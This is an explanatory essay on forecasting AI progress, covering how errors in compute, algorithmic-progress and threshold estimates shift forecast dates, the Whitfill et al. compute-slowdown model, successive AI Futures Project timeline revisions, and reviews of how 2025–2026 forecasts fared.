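Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, misjudging its current level by a factor of four shifts a forecast date by only about seven months. Errors in the growth rate, or in the amount of effective compute a capability requires, can shift the date by years.

### From a factor to a number of years

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the estimate of its current level is wrong by a factor *e*, the date moves by

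$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln e}{\ln g}$$

A fourfold error therefore costs 0.6 years when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 1.3 years when it grows threefold.

Several links in the chain contribute to such an error. In the illustration below, an uncertainty factor of 1.3 means the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate times 1.3.

| Link | Uncertainty factor | Share of the combined variance |
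|---|---|---|
| Power to chips | 1.3 | 4% |
| Utilisation | 1.5 | 9% |
| Share of computation for training | 2 | 25% |
| Algorithmic progress | 3 | 63% |

Multiplying the four factors gives 11.7, but that assumes every estimate is wrong in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$e = \exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.3)^2 + (\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} \approx 4.0$$

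The largest factor dominates. Perfect knowledge of the power-to-chips ratio and of utilisation would reduce the combined factor only from 4.0 to 3.7.

### Errors in a growth rate

Published estimates of algorithmic progress include both 3-fold and 6-fold a year. After five years, these differ by 2^5, or 32-fold. The effect on a date depends on how far away the target is. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold under the lower estimate and 27-fold under the higher one:

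| Growth in effective compute still needed | Years at 13.5× a year | Years at 27× a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 10^4× | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 10^6× | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^12× | 10.6 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

A fourfold error in the current level shifts the forecast date by about half a year in every row. The growth rate matters more when the target is over a thousand times today's effective compute. This is why the low rate of algorithmic progress in biological anchors made the forecast nine years later in the simplified example above.

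### Shared causes and an uncertain threshold

Errors in different links often have a common cause. If lenders lost confidence in AI, developers would build fewer data centres, move chips from research to paying customers, and run fewer of the experiments that improve algorithms. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the combined factor in the illustration rises from 4.0 to about 7.4. If all four errors are in the same direction, the combined factor is the full 11.7, which makes the forecast date 1.1 years later if growth is tenfold a year and 2.2 years later if it is threefold.

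Errors can also cancel, which can hide them. Researchers often credit algorithms with whatever improvement compute does not explain, so if they underestimate compute growth, they overestimate algorithmic progress. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 6-fold, but a forecaster believes the figures are 3-fold and 9-fold. Both pairs multiply to 27, so the forecaster's dates look right while both trends continue. If compute then stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the forecaster would expect 81-fold growth over the next two years, but the true figure would be 36-fold.

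The threshold, meaning the effective compute a capability needs, is usually less certain than anything in the chain. Suppose it is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the forecast date is then uncertain by three years either way. Adding the independent fourfold error from the chain widens this range by only about three weeks in each direction.

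### A model of slower growth in computation

Leading developers can't grow faster than the rest of the industry forever, yet most simple extrapolations assume that compute will keep growing at its past rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon.

They assume that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective training compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* the algorithmic multiplier. They also assume that *A* improves at a rate that depends on experiment compute, *E*:

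$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here *λ* is how strongly extra experiment compute speeds up progress, and *β* is how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better. Research labour does not appear. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers keep accelerating progress without more chips.

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E^λ*/*A^β*. This rate settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experiment compute, because faster improvement makes *A^β* outgrow *E^λ*, which slows progress, and slower improvement has the opposite effect. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap from this steady rate disappears within months.

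If training and experiments keep fixed shares of total R&D compute, *R*, then

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

where *g* is a logarithmic growth rate and *γ* is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. More R&D compute helps twice, through larger training runs and through the experiments that improve algorithms. Since the time horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025, *γ* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

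Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to check that *γ* is constant. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. If *γ* is constant, time horizon should rise with training compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. Most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, though some of the Llama figures came from running METR's tasks directly, with less care than METR usually takes.

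A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level (a shared-slope *R*² of 0.906). The largest models fell below the line, perhaps because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the big ones. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same loss under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. This raised *R*² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

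The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and it tests only the link from compute to time horizon. Because methods stay the same within each family, the comparison can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute alone. The same slope implies that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown moves the forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

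A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth they require is still to come when it begins. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would arrive one year late, and one due four years later would arrive four years late. The delays are also longer if returns to compute diminish. Under a curve that flattens at the top, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (*R*² of 0.972), a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

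### Research labour in 2026

Whitfill and colleagues considered human labour in an appendix. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute's growth rate reduced the time horizon's growth rate by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the number of human staff grows slowly, but AI labour can grow much faster.

The main evidence against leaving labour out is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found progress about twice as fast without faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is met when the pace doubles and AI, rather than extra compute, can plausibly explain the doubling. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

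The original equation could produce a doubling only if the logarithmic growth rate of R&D compute also doubled, for example from fourfold to sixteenfold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent on compute at about six times its average 2025 rate, partly because prices had risen. Extra R&D compute may explain some of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, but probably not all of it.

The appendix's equation that includes labour fits better. Suppose R&D compute keeps growing fourfold a year while AI raises the growth of effective research labour from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year. With the appendix's parameter values, the time horizon's growth rate rises by a factor of 1.55, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Halving the growth rate of compute would then reduce the time horizon's growth rate by only 28%. That figure is probably too low, because AI systems that do research also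 run on chips, so a chip shortage would slow the growth of labour too.

The model is also weak because it assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate. METR's later data show it doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024 instead of every seven, with no sign of a matching jump in training compute. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes in November 2025, about five doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. The horizon would reach that length in late 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or in spring 2027 if each took 3.5. On the faster trend, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay this milestone.

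### How AI 2027 and its successor combine the pieces

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The scenario's supplement on computation, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), multiplied three yearly growth factors. Chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories would make 1.65 times as many, so the world's computing capacity would grow about 2.25-fold. The leading company's share would grow 1.5-fold, so its own capacity would grow 3.4-fold. Assuming 40% utilisation, Dean converted this capacity to FLOP and divided it among uses. By 2027, 35% would go to experiments, 20% to generating training data and 5% to 10% to running AI researchers.

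The chip forecasts have held up well. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted about 20 million sold. For OpenAI, 3.4-fold growth from Dean's estimate of 460,000 at the end of 2024 gives 1.6 million a year later, compared with Epoch AI's 1.7 million. The worldwide projection was close partly by luck, because Dean's starting point was too high and the growth rate for 2025 was too low.

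A separate model in *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's time horizon to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. With median parameters, the forecast was January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, and September 2028 if all doublings were equally hard.

The AI Futures Project's next model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), connects capability and inputs through effective compute. It uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff, would need. It then simulates how quickly a leading developer reaches that level. Training compute follows a separate forecast, while software improves through experiment compute, coding labour and research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. As AI takes over coding and then research taste, software improves faster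 and raises effective compute further.

With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change from the *AI 2027* model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI help before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Experiment compute added as an input to software progress | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
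| Other parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Only about one year of the five-year shift came from lower forecasts of the inputs. Most of the rest came from changes in how the model converts inputs into progress, including a correction for improvements getting harder to find.

Much of that delay disappeared in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, shortened the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. The lower threshold alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

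The largest revision followed METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. All of them now expect an AI that could replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

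The forecast changed mainly because of a new estimate of how much AI speeds up research at one company, rather than new figures for chips or power. Keeping only the simulations that match the estimated 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

### What extrapolating capability gains and loses

Extrapolating capability directly avoids the conversions from watts to loss and any errors in them. However, a capability trend does not show when an input is about to run short, so the AI Futures Model also simulates the inputs.

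Forecasting a date from a capability trend also requires a threshold. Kokotajlo asked whether an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one month or one of 100 years. These thresholds differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, so choosing the higher one moves the forecast date back by 3.4 years if the time horizon doubles every four months and by six years if it doubles every seven.

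The shape of the curve is similarly uncertain. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite, which an exponential curve never does. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a curve in which successive doublings take less time. In its December 2025 model, switching to an exponential delayed Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

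Capability also gets harder to measure as it rises. Building longer tasks and timing people on them costs more. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have nearly given up measuring time horizons by 2027. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it acknowledged that this slightly changed what it was estimating. By November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

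Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives to the time horizon: AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. They prefer uplift because its threshold is clearer. Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a requirement of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. The wait is then

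$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives spring 2028. This date depends on a starting value that is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in April 2026, but a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2 and considered its own figures too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds almost a year.

All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same three people chose the parameters for every method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have subconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

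### Whether the inputs or the conversion caused the misses

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

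| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd's forecast) | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd's forecast) | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
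| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Some forecasts were accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The survey's forecasts were close on three other benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Forecasts a year ahead can look good even when the assumed growth rate is wrong, because the error has had little time to compound.

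Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to one from 10% to 20% when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale.

Todd's two FrontierMath forecasts implied that the logarithm of the odds of success, which rises steadily with ability, would increase by about 1.1 a year from 2026 to 2030. The actual scores imply an increase of 3.2 in the first nine months of 2026, about four times the forecast rate.

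Both of Todd's reasons concern capability trends rather than the supply of chips. Dean's forecasts of computing capacity were close to the outcome, and there is no evidence that training compute grew faster than expected. Most of the misses therefore more likely came from the conversion of compute to capability. This evidence is indirect, because most of the forecasts Todd scored don't include an expected amount of compute.

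*AI 2027* also supports this explanation, because its capability forecasts were too fast even though its chip forecasts were about right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and their group later raised this to between 70% and 90%. In the scenario, an automated coder arrives 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive in late 2027, and at 90% in March 2027.

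*AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic had about $65 billion that month. Because revenue helps pay for later data centres, forecasters who underestimated it may also have underestimated how much computing capacity developers will have in 2027 and 2028.
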